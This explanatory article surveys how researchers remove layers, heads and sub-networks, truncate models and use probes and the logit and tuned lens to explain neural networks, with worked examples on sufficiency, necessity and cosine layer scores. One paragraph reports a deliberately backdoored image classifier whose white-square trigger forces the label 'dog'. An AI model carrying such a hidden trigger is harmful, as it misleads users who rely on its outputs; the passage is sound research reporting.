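# Explaining Deep Networks by Removing Layers and Sub-networks

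## What does removing parts of a network tell us about it?

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of examples, without anyone specifying the intermediate steps of the computation. The weights of a trained network can be inspected, but reading them rarely explains why the network labels one photograph "fig" or finishes one sentence with "Mary". A common way to learn more is to remove part of the network, run the rest, and compare its outputs with those of the full network.

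Engineers also remove parts of networks, to reduce the memory and computation they need. They use most of the same tools as people who want to explain a network, and they report similar results, namely how much was removed and how much accuracy remains. Those results are enough for an engineer, but someone who wants an explanation still has to ask whether the smaller network works the way the large one does or only gives the same answers.

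### Layers and the path around them

A network is a sequence of processing steps, called layers. We write h₀ for the input, converted to a list of numbers, and f₁, f₂ and so on for the layers. In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so h₁ = f₁(h₀) and h₂ = f₂(h₁). If we remove f₁, then f₂ receives h₀ instead of h₁. This is a kind of input f₂ never received in training, and it may be the wrong size.

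Many modern networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output: h₁ = h₀ + f₁(h₀). Removing f₁ leaves h₁ = h₀, which has the right size for the next layer, so the network still runs, though not necessarily well. The final state is h₀ plus the sum of all the layers' outputs. Deleting a layer removes its output from that sum and also changes the output of every later layer, because each layer's input is the sum up to that point.

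The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has this form. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Each layer is a block with two parts. The attention part has several heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a small plain network) then processes each position separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls the running total a "residual stream" that all these parts read from and write to. The paper studies GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. Because both parts of a block add their output to the stream, either can be removed without the other, so papers on compression often refer to "attention layers" and "MLP layers" separately.

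### Three operations, and the choices each one forces

Truncation cuts the network off after some layer and reads a prediction from there, to test whether the answer is already available at that depth. Layer removal deletes one or more layers from anywhere in the sequence and connects the rest, to test whether the later layers still work without them. Finer forms of pruning remove single weights, neurons, the filters of an image classifier, attention heads, or the connections between them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights in no particular pattern and often doesn't make the network faster on ordinary hardware, and structured pruning, which removes whole units. It counts layer removal as structured pruning.

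Later parts of a network use the output of the part being removed, so the experimenter has to supply a replacement value. Researchers call this ablation, and the simplest version replaces the output with zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, because later parts may rely on the missing part's usual output as a constant offset. They instead use the part's average output over a set of reference sentences, which removes whatever varies between those sentences and keeps whatever is constant. A third option is to use the same part's output on a different input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this option, citing an argument that zeros and averages push a network into states no real input would produce.

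When a part's values are replaced with values from a run on another input, the choice of that input determines which parts the experiment can identify. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Substituting values from a run on "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that process the landmark. Using values from an Italian version of the original prompt instead identifies the parts that register the language. The experiment does not detect parts that respond the same way to both prompts, however much they contribute to the output.

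After removing parts of a network, engineers often retrain it to recover lost accuracy. Retraining makes the original network harder to explain, because the remaining weights change and can take over what the deleted parts did. Most research on language models in this field freezes the weights and learns or tests only a mask, a set of on/off switches that defines which parts stay active.

One-shot methods score every part of the intact network and delete all the low scorers together, while iterative methods delete a little at a time and measure again after each step. The automated search of Conmy and colleagues works backwards from the output, testing each connection in turn, and permanently removes a connection if this changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. Users can choose the order in which connections are tested, and this order affected the results in one of their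 experiments.

Finally, researchers need to specify whether a part is important for a single photograph, for one task such as picking the right name in a sentence, or for the model's work in general. Tropeano and colleagues rank attention layers using eight passages of general web text, each 2,048 tokens long, then test the pruned models on different material, such as science questions and film reviews. Such a ranking describes the model's average behaviour and does not explain any single answer.

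### The first skeletons

Researchers began trimming networks to understand them soon after the modern way of training networks was developed. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative, which measures how fast the error changes as the unit's output is reduced slightly. They trained the network, removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated the process.

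One stated purpose was to describe a network by a few rules instead of a mass of numbers, even at some loss of accuracy. They remarked that one may prefer a simple network that gets 95% of cases right to a complex one that gets them all. Their clearest example has four on/off inputs, A to D. The output should be on when A and B are both on, and also when all four inputs are off. Training produced one hidden unit for the rule and one for the exception, with average relevance scores of 1.49 and 0.17. Trimming the second unit would leave a network that follows "A and B" and is right in 15 of the 16 cases. That rule describes the trimmed network exactly, but it omits the full network's handling of the sixteenth case.

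A more troubling example involved telling eastbound from westbound trains in a set of drawings, using seven features. Either of two pairs of features is sufficient: a long car and a triangular load, or an open car and white wheels. The full network used nearly all seven features because six of them partly correlate with the answer. When it was trimmed to two inputs, with retraining after each removal, it kept one of the sufficient pairs in all 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would do so only 9.5% of the time, so this is an impressive result for a method meant to find short rules. But the full network had not been using a two-feature rule, so the skeleton solves the problem in a simpler way than the full network did.

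### "Not needed" and "how it works"

If a network still performs a task after part of it is removed, one could claim that the removed part was not needed, or that the remaining part is how the full model performs the task. People conflate these claims because one experiment seems to support both, but the experiment is direct evidence only for the first, and only for the inputs and replacement value used. Even a part that is not needed may contribute to every answer the full model gives, because another part may be able to compensate when it is removed.

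The second claim can fail outright. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, studied VGG-16, an image classifier whose neurons output zero when inactive. Removing an active neuron changes the input to the next layer, which can activate neurons that were inactive when the full network processed the same image. The researchers built a pruning procedure that deliberately seeks out such cases while preserving the response. When it kept a tenth of the neurons, about 69% of them had been inactive in the original network. Because the procedure was designed to produce this failure, the figure shows what the usual goal of pruning permits, not what typically happens. For one version of a published method, the share was about 8%.

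A different problem is that a flexible enough search can evidently assemble a behaviour from weights that were never organised to produce it. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched language models for sub-networks that predict the next token from the current token alone, as a table of word pairs would. In Pythia 1B, a model with a billion weights, the best sub-network matched such a table with a correlation of 0.987. The same search reached 0.896 on a version of the model with random, untrained weights, and 0.986 when only the numbers that represent the tokens came from the trained model. These searches did not favour small sub-networks, which gave them a lot of freedom. Chang and Bergen use further evidence to argue that their sub-networks matter in the trained models, mainly that removing them badly damages the full model's predictions.

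### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

A sub-network is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces the behaviour when everything else is off, and necessary if switching it off in the full model destroys the behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, runs a simple test of sufficiency. It sets every component to zero except a proposed circuit (a sub-network put forward as the mechanism behind one behaviour) and checks whether the behaviour survives. Researchers often grade sufficiency instead of giving a yes or no. Faithfulness measures how closely the sub-network's outputs match those of the full model on stated inputs.

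Chang and Bergen point out that a circuit can be necessary without being sufficient, if it performs one indispensable step of a task, or sufficient without being necessary, if it duplicates work done elsewhere. The full model is trivially both, so people also require the circuit to be minimal.

"Minimal" has more than one meaning. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) calls a sufficient set of input words minimal if no smaller set inside it gives the same prediction. A single prediction can have several such sets. Wang and colleagues use a looser condition for circuits, in which each part must make a difference after some other parts have been removed. Neither condition guarantees the smallest possible sub-network, which usually takes too much computation to find. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for sufficient circuits in simulated nervous systems, therefore reports the smallest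 sizes its search found without claiming to prove that they are the smallest possible.

### Two parts that cover for each other

A small example shows how one of these properties can hold without another. Let a model's score be 3·max(A, B) − 2, where A and B are the outputs of two parts, both equal to 1 on the given input. Removing a part sets its output to zero.

| Parts left | max(A, B) | Score |
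|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | −2 |

Removing either A or B alone leaves the score unchanged, so testing parts one at a time gives both an importance of zero. A one-shot method that deletes every part with zero importance removes both, and the score falls to −2.

Stepwise pruning avoids that accident. It tries A first, sees no change and deletes it. Then it tries B, sees the score drop by 3, and keeps it. The result is sufficient, and nothing more can go. But had it started with B, it would have kept A. The pruned model contains whichever part the search tested last, and a report that "B is the mechanism" would be a report about the order of the tests. (If the replacement value were the average over inputs on which A and B are always 1, removing both would change nothing either.)

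In the terms above, A and B are each sufficient but neither is necessary, while the pair is both. The pair is too large under Camburu's condition, since A alone is sufficient, but it meets Wang and colleagues' condition, since each part matters once the other is gone. Wang and colleagues add a second condition, completeness, to detect circuits that are missing parts. A circuit is complete if it still matches the full model whenever the same parts are knocked out of both. For example, if A is knocked out, the circuit that contains only A scores −2, while the full model, which still has B, scores 1. The gap of 3 shows that the circuit is missing a part. The number of possible knockouts grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them.

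The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives credit to both parts but does not show whether one can substitute for the other. It averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, and here it gives A and B 1.5 each, which is better than zero. It would also give them 1.5 each if the score were 1.5·A + 1.5·B − 2, a model in which neither part can substitute for the other and removing either one lowers the score by 1.5. Camburu makes the same criticism about words in a review, where equal weights do not show whether a prediction needs both words or either one would be enough.

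If min replaces max, removing either part gives −2, so each part is necessary and neither is sufficient. Something similar may explain a result in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traced how four language models handle the distinction between living and non-living things. The circuits sufficient for the task were often large, yet corrupting only the 20 highest-ranked connections pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. The paper presents this as evidence of a compact necessary core. That may be right, but identifying connections that break the task when corrupted doesn't show how the models perform it.

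It also helps to start from a run in which the behaviour is absent and restore parts one at a time. In the max example, restoring either A or B alone raises the score from −2 to 1, so this test finds both. In the min example, it finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda describe removal as testing what is "necessary to maintain" a behaviour and restoration as testing what is "sufficient to restore" it.

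Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalized this to three ways in which parts can combine: AND (like min), OR (like max) and ADDER (a plain sum). They show that the smallest sub-network that is as faithful as possible contains every AND connection, every ADDER connection and any one connection from each OR. Removal-based searches therefore cannot recover an OR in full. Stepwise searches find part of it, and searches that rank all connections in a single pass by a gradient estimate find none of it, much as in the table. They propose running both a removal search and a restoration search and comparing the results. The two searches must work at the same level of detail, because otherwise the comparison puts plain sums in the wrong category.

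Trained models do contain parts that cover for each other. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the correct name to the output of GPT-2 small, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name had taken over. This is a harder case than max(A, B), where both parts are active from the start, because here the removal itself activates the substitute. Real substitutes tend to be imperfect, though. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup parts restored about 70% of the lost effect, and the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see.

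## What can a network do if it is cut off at an earlier layer?

If we cut a network off after layer k, we are left with hₖ, the list of numbers that layer k outputs. Layer k was trained to provide input to the next layer rather than to produce an answer, so we also need a read-out, a function that turns hₖ into a prediction. Measuring how often the prediction is right for every k gives a curve of accuracy against depth, but this curve does not necessarily show how the network's answer develops.

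The curve depends on the read-out as well as the layer. One can train a new classifier on hₖ, apply the model's own final step directly to hₖ, or retrain the whole shortened network. These options can give quite different curves for the same model.

### A new classifier on every layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze a trained image classifier and trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer. The probe for layer k computes softmax(W·hₖ + b), where hₖ is the layer's output, W and b are the probe's trained weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because a probe can only weight and add the numbers it receives, it classifies well only if the layers before it have already made the categories easy to separate.

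In ResNet-50, a classifier with residual connections, the probes' error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first residual block, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error fell at almost every step, although ordinary training optimizes only the network's final output.

Information about the category does not build up with depth, because a layer computes its output from its input and cannot add information about the image that the input lacked. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the category, which depends on how the information is represented. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the same picture written as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone decide whether to run.

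A good probe score is weak evidence that the network has learned anything at that layer, because the probe itself is trained. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that later layers use what the probe finds. Suppose two different numbers in hₖ each encode the answer, and the later layers use only one of them. A probe could rely entirely on the other and be right every time, but erasing that number would not change the model's output.

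### The model's own output head, applied early

A language model ends by rescaling its final state (LayerNorm) and multiplying it by an "unembedding" matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a blogger writing as nostalgebraist, applies the same operations to hₖ instead of the final state and requires no training.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this amounts to removing layers. In a model with L layers and residual connections, the final state is hₖ plus the outputs of all the later layers:

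full model: LayerNorm(hₖ + fₖ₊₁(hₖ) + … + f_L(h_L₋₁)) · W_U

logit lens: LayerNorm(hₖ) · W_U

The lens sets every later output to zero, so Wang and colleagues' objection to zero ablation applies to it too.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, argue that a high logit lens score means more than a high probe score, because it shows the answer lies along a direction the model itself decodes. The model does decode that direction at its final step, but the layers in between also read hₖ and may use it differently. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, notes that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information they rely on may never appear as a top token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, classes the logit lens as correlational for this reason.

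Low scores are harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a format that the output step cannot read. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave poor results on several model families, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read instead of a plausible next one. The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token frequencies differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas those of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

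Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes hₖ through a learned correction:

tuned lens: LayerNorm(Aₖhₖ + bₖ) · W_U

The constant bₖ approximates what the later layers usually add, and the matrix Aₖ translates between the formats of layer k and the final layer. The correction is trained to reproduce the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct, so it has no labels to learn the task from independently. The corrected predictions matched the final output much better in all the models tested, with far less bias.

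The drawback is that the tuned lens learns to anticipate the layers that were cut off, which *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes as compensating for them. Its output at layer 5 is a good forecast of the final answer, which isn't quite the same as an answer the model has already reached by that layer.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same information as the lens. They searched for the directions in hₖ whose erasure most changed the lens's output, then erased those directions in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. I would put more weight on this result than on any accuracy curve, because the later layers still ran and the erasure might not have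 affected their output. In a related test on a smaller Pythia model, the lens and the model responded less similarly at early layers than at late ones.

### Retraining what is left

Engineers who truncate a network usually retrain all of it. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) adapted four image classifiers to read chest X-rays. The classifiers had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers cut blocks of layers from the end of each network, attached a new classification layer and retrained every weight on a dataset of 224,316 X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with a given label above a random one without it, averaged over six labels.

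Removing one block changed the AUC by between −0.07% and +0.24%, with no statistically significant loss, and made the models 1.4 to 4.2 times smaller. EfficientNetB0 could lose two blocks without a significant drop. In the other three models, removing a second block lowered the AUC by 1.33% to 3.70%. With four blocks removed, MNASNet was less than a hundredth of its original size, and its AUC fell by only 6.4%.

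A good score after truncation shows that the smaller design is large enough for the task, but it is weak evidence of what the early layers held before retraining. Ke and colleagues also trained sixteen full-size models from random weights, and these scored only about 0.015 AUC lower on average than the same models starting from ImageNet weights, so most of the performance evidently comes from the training on X-rays. The study did not include truncated models trained from random weights, which would have helped to separate the effect of the design from that of the pretrained early layers.

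The shortened networks also produced sharper heat maps of the regions behind a diagnosis, because some of the removed blocks shrink the image as they process it. Ke and colleagues suggest that sharper maps could help clinicians check predictions. However, the maps describe the retrained model, and the evidence for better localisation is a few example X-rays.

In *NetCut*, Zandigohar, Erdoğmuş and Schirner (2021) needed a classifier for a prosthetic hand that could choose between five grasps within 0.9 milliseconds of receiving a camera image. They made 148 shortened versions of seven networks and retrained each one. In InceptionV3, they compared cutting at every possible layer with cutting only between blocks. Removing a whole block instead of keeping part of it often did not reduce accuracy, and otherwise reduced it by less than 0.03, so they considered only cuts between blocks in their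 search. Retraining may be one reason the exact cutting point mattered so little.

DenseNet and InceptionV3 lost little accuracy even after more than 100 layers were removed, while the MobileNets got worse from the first cut. Zandigohar and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may have more features specific to their original task that a simpler task doesn't need. Another possible explanation is that MobileNets, which are compact by design, have less spare capacity to relearn the task. Accuracy after retraining is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

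In the classic language study, *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed layers from three 12-layer models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, then trained each shortened model on seven language tasks. Removing the top layers worked best when they removed four or six layers, and removing the bottom layers worked worst in every model.

Two of the tasks had only 277 and 408 test examples, so a handful of answers could move the score by several points. Averaging the published scores over the other five gives these losses:

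| Top layers removed | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 12 | 0.51 | −0.35 (a gain) | 0.43 |
| 4 of 12 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 6 of 12 | 1.93 | 0.90 | 1.40 |

The paper's own averages for six layers show a much bigger difference between the models (2.91 points for BERT and 0.89 for RoBERTa), but they appear to include the two small tasks only for BERT.

The number of layers needed also depended on the task. With only its first three layers, XLNet stayed within one point of its full score at spotting duplicate questions, but it needed most of its layers to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sajjad and colleagues also tried training the full model on a task before cutting and retraining it, which mostly made little difference. They conclude that cutting first loses nothing critical to the task. One would also expect this result if the model learns much of what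 the task requires in the final round of training.

### When the shorter network does better

RoBERTa's small gain could be an accident of training. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) studied the effect without changing the original network. They attached six internal classifiers to frozen image classifiers, at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation, and looked for images that an internal classifier got right. They called the computation after that point "overthinking", which is wasteful if the final answer is also right and destructive if it is wrong.

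The main example was VGG-16 on a task with 200 categories, where the full network classified 59% of the images correctly. The first internal classifier was already right on 24%. On another 16% of the images, the full network was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. In total, at least one of the seven classifiers was right on 75% of the images.

Nobody could achieve that 75% in practice, because it requires knowing which classifier is right for each image. Seven classifiers that make somewhat different mistakes will also get more images right between them than any one does alone, even if the last layers do no harm. The best single internal classifier in VGG-16 scored 59.3%, against 58.6% for the full network, and in the other three frozen networks none beat the final output on this task. When Kaya and colleagues stopped the network as soon as a classifier was confident enough,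 which is a practical rule, VGG-16 reached 60.4% at best. So the later layers do spoil some correct answers, but in most of these networks they correct a larger number of wrong ones.

The result was clearer in a network deliberately trained to have a backdoor: it labeled almost any image "dog" if a small white square appeared in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output 12%. In this network the late layers do override an answer that was available earlier, and stopping at the first confident classifier brought accuracy back to 84%.

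Halawi and colleagues found something similar in language models, using the logit lens. They gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with consistently wrong labels, such as "negative" for every positive review, then asked for the label of a new text. Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the examples were correct; when they were wrong, it was much the same in the early layers, then diverged at a "critical layer" and fell. In GPT-J, this divergence came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

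Removing everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised its average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the prompt contained wrong examples, and lowered it from 65.5% to 64.0% when the examples were correct. The gains were much smaller for GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points), with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find the same rise and fall in BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, which the logit lens could not decode.

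The truncation result only shows that something after layer 16 lowers accuracy on these prompts. To find out what, Halawi and colleagues removed the late attention heads of GPT-J but kept the late MLPs, and accuracy rose to 47.6%, almost as high as when they removed the whole layers. Removing only the late MLPs left accuracy at 38.0%. They then used a toy dataset to identify five heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples. Zeroing these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, while zeroing five random heads had little effect.

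This makes "overthinking" a slightly misleading name. The late heads copy the pattern in the prompt, which helps unless the pattern is wrong, as it is here. If a user wanted the labels swapped, the full model's answer would be the better one. Truncation identifies this copying only because the experiment compares two kinds of prompt that differ in one respect.

### Early read-outs in newer language models

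Researchers still use both lenses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, use the logit lens to measure a "decision margin", the correct option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong option at each layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the logit lens at two points inside each layer, before the attention part and before the MLP, to trace where models suppress the correct count when counting characters. This suppression resembles the pattern Halawi and colleagues found, but it occurs without false examples in the prompt.

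*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens to support a "guess-then-refine" account, in which early layers produce an initial guess at the next token and later layers revise it. It also finds that when a fact takes several tokens to state, the first token needs more computation than the rest. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* summarises related work in which early guesses tend to be tokens that are probable in general, and later layers then take the context into account.

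Some of that lean toward frequent words could come from the lens. If an early state contains little information about the next token, a read-out trained to match the final output does best by predicting tokens in proportion to how common they are. A tuned lens would show frequent words as predictions even if the model had not formed any. A better test would be to erase the supposed prediction and run the remaining layers, as Belrose and colleagues did with their directions.

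The case for stopping a model at an earlier layer has weakened since the BERT studies. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) examines early exit, which saves computation by stopping at a layer where the answer is already available. It scored several generations of models on how much they could gain from early exit under the idealised assumption that the best stopping layer is known. Scores declined from Llama2-7B to newer models, which suggests that newer models have fewer layers to spare. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones, and further training after the initial run tended to lower the score. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, scored lower than models that use all their weights. The pattern across layers depended mainly on the model and only weakly on the task, so a stopping layer that works for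 one model may not work for its successor.

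## How can we tell whether a single layer matters?

Truncation removes every layer after a chosen one, so we can't tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy. To test a single layer, we can delete only that layer and measure accuracy again without retraining. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this with two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

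The first network was a 15-layer VGG, which has no residual connections. Every layer had the same number of channels, so any layer could be removed without a mismatch in size. Deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. The second was a 110-layer residual network made of 54 blocks. Deleting one block usually made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image, where it caused a modest loss.

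### Many paths of different lengths

To explain the difference, Veit and colleagues wrote out what a residual network computes. With two blocks, the final state is

h₂ = h₀ + f₁(h₀) + f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, the input can reach the output through both blocks, through either one alone, or through neither, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a block removes only the half of the paths that run through it. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

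Deleting one block removes half the paths, but most of the lost paths are long. In a network with 54 blocks, the average path passes through 27 of them, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35. If we delete d blocks out of n, the share of paths of length x that survive is C(n−d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. One deletion leaves 81% of the paths that are 10 blocks long and 50% of those that are 27 blocks long. Ten deletions leave about 10% and 0.04% of them, respectively.

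Training also seems to depend mostly on the short paths. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, arrives through paths of each length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, to keep the paths about that short. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the ordinary network. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42%, while two 110-layer networks with the same number of weights had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. This result shows that a shallow design is enough for this task, but not that the deep network works like a shallow one.

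The title compares the paths to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer. Veit and colleagues supported this comparison by showing that the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random, and also as they shuffled the order of the blocks. But the comparison is loose. Because f₂ is not linear, f₂(h₀ + f₁(h₀)) does not split into one output for the path through f₂ alone and another for the path through both blocks, so the paths have no separate outputs to count as votes. The rise in error, though smooth, was also large. The error was around 20% with ten blocks deleted, more than three times the usual figure, and performance fell sharply with twenty deleted.

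### Resetting a layer instead of deleting it

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, left the layer in place but replaced its trained weights, either with the random weights it had before training or with new random weights drawn from the same distribution. If the network's performance barely dropped, they called the layer "ambient". Otherwise, they called it "critical".

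In a small plain network trained to recognise handwritten digits, replacing any one layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to the random weights it had before training did this only for the first layer, and resetting any later layer had little effect on accuracy. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict whether the layer was critical.

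Both sets of replacement weights are untrained, so the difference must come from the other layers, which adapted during training to one particular set of random values. The other layers therefore still depend on an ambient layer in this network. The experiment shows that the network didn't need to train that layer, whereas deleting it would test whether the network needs the layer at all. In residual networks this distinction is smaller, because blocks that tolerated their original random weights also tolerated fresh ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the path around the block dominates.

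They also found that whether a layer matters depends on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. On ImageNet, resetting one block of ResNet-50 raised the error from 34.74% to an average of 38.54%. In the much deeper ResNet-152, the error rose only from 31.74% to 32.42%. (Both averages leave out the first block of each stage, which tends to be critical.) Layers that are ambient individually are generally not ambient together. Resetting all of them at once made deeper networks fail, but the researchers could reset about half by choosing carefully, for example by taking every other block.

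Residual blocks can reduce a network's error even if their weights stay random. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with most of its residual blocks frozen at their starting values, and the error was 35.75%, compared with 41.50% when they left those blocks out.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

Belrose and colleagues repeated the single-deletion test on a transformer as a side experiment in their work on the tuned lens. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text.

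Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) did this on a larger scale in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, using four GPT-2 models, four Pythia models and a million tokens of text. They tried deleting each layer and swapping each pair of neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, with deeper models holding up better. But interfering with the first layer again ruined predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that neighbouring layers there can do their work in either order.

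The first layer is probably exceptional because removing it gives the later layers input unlike anything they received in training. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the step that turns tokens into numbers.

From these and other measurements, they propose that a model works in four stages: it joins tokens into words and names, builds up features of the text, turns those features into candidate predictions, and finally removes what is no longer needed. The deletions alone only distinguish the fragile first and last layers from the robust middle ones. They drew the line between the second and third stages using other evidence, such as logit lens readings, which barely approach the final answer until about halfway through the model.

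An average over a million tokens can also hide a layer's importance for a small subset of them. Many tokens are easy to predict, and a layer that determines the answer only for dates, for example, would look almost useless.

### A cheap score based on direction

Deleting every layer in turn is slow in a large model, so engineers often use a shortcut. They run the full model once and compare the state x that enters each layer with the state y that leaves it:

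cosine score = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), averaged over tokens

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two states. A layer that leaves the state's direction unchanged scores 0, and one that rotates it by 90 degrees scores 1. Researchers also call this score block influence. It needs no labels, and a single pass over the data scores all the layers. The reasoning is sound in the extreme case, because deleting a layer whose output equals its input cannot change anything.

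A layer with a score near zero can still matter, because the score measures how far the state moves, regardless of which parts of it the later layers use. Suppose a layer turns (10, 0.1) into (10, −0.1). The cosine is 99.99/100.01, so the score is only 0.0002. But if the next layer depends only on the sign of the second number, deleting this layer changes the answer. If the layer instead produces (−10, 0.1), the score is 1.9998, almost the maximum, yet deleting the layer leaves the answer the same.

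Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that this can go as wrong as one likes. Take any set of labelled examples with no repeats, and any positive number ε, however small. Their theorem states that there is a transformer that meets two conditions:

1. One of its middle layers has a cosine score of exactly ε, and every other layer scores higher.
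2. The full model gets every example right, and without that layer it gets every example wrong.

A simplified version of their construction has three blocks. The state is three numbers, and the model answers "A" if, at the end, the first number is larger than the second, and "B" otherwise. The correct answer is "A".

| Block | State in the full model | Cosine score | State without block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
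| (start) | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1: adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
| 2: adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | |
| 3: adds 100 times the first number to itself, takes 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |

Removing block 2 changes the model's answer from "A" to "B", although block 2 has by far the lowest score. The construction requires a later block to amplify block 2's small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. It also requires the other blocks to make large changes to numbers that don't affect the answer, which inflates their scores.

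### How often the cosine score is wrong

A theorem about a purpose-built transformer is little evidence about trained ones, so Hinostroza and colleagues also deleted layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the layers at the very beginning and end, which are obviously important, and compared the remaining 28 in each model. Deleting layers with higher cosine scores tended to reduce accuracy more. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation.

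They then ranked the layers both ways. The cosine score put a layer in the wrong place 93.8% of the time, but exact placement is a very strict test. A random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and many layers differ so little in their effect that their true order is partly noise. The share of placements that counted as substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

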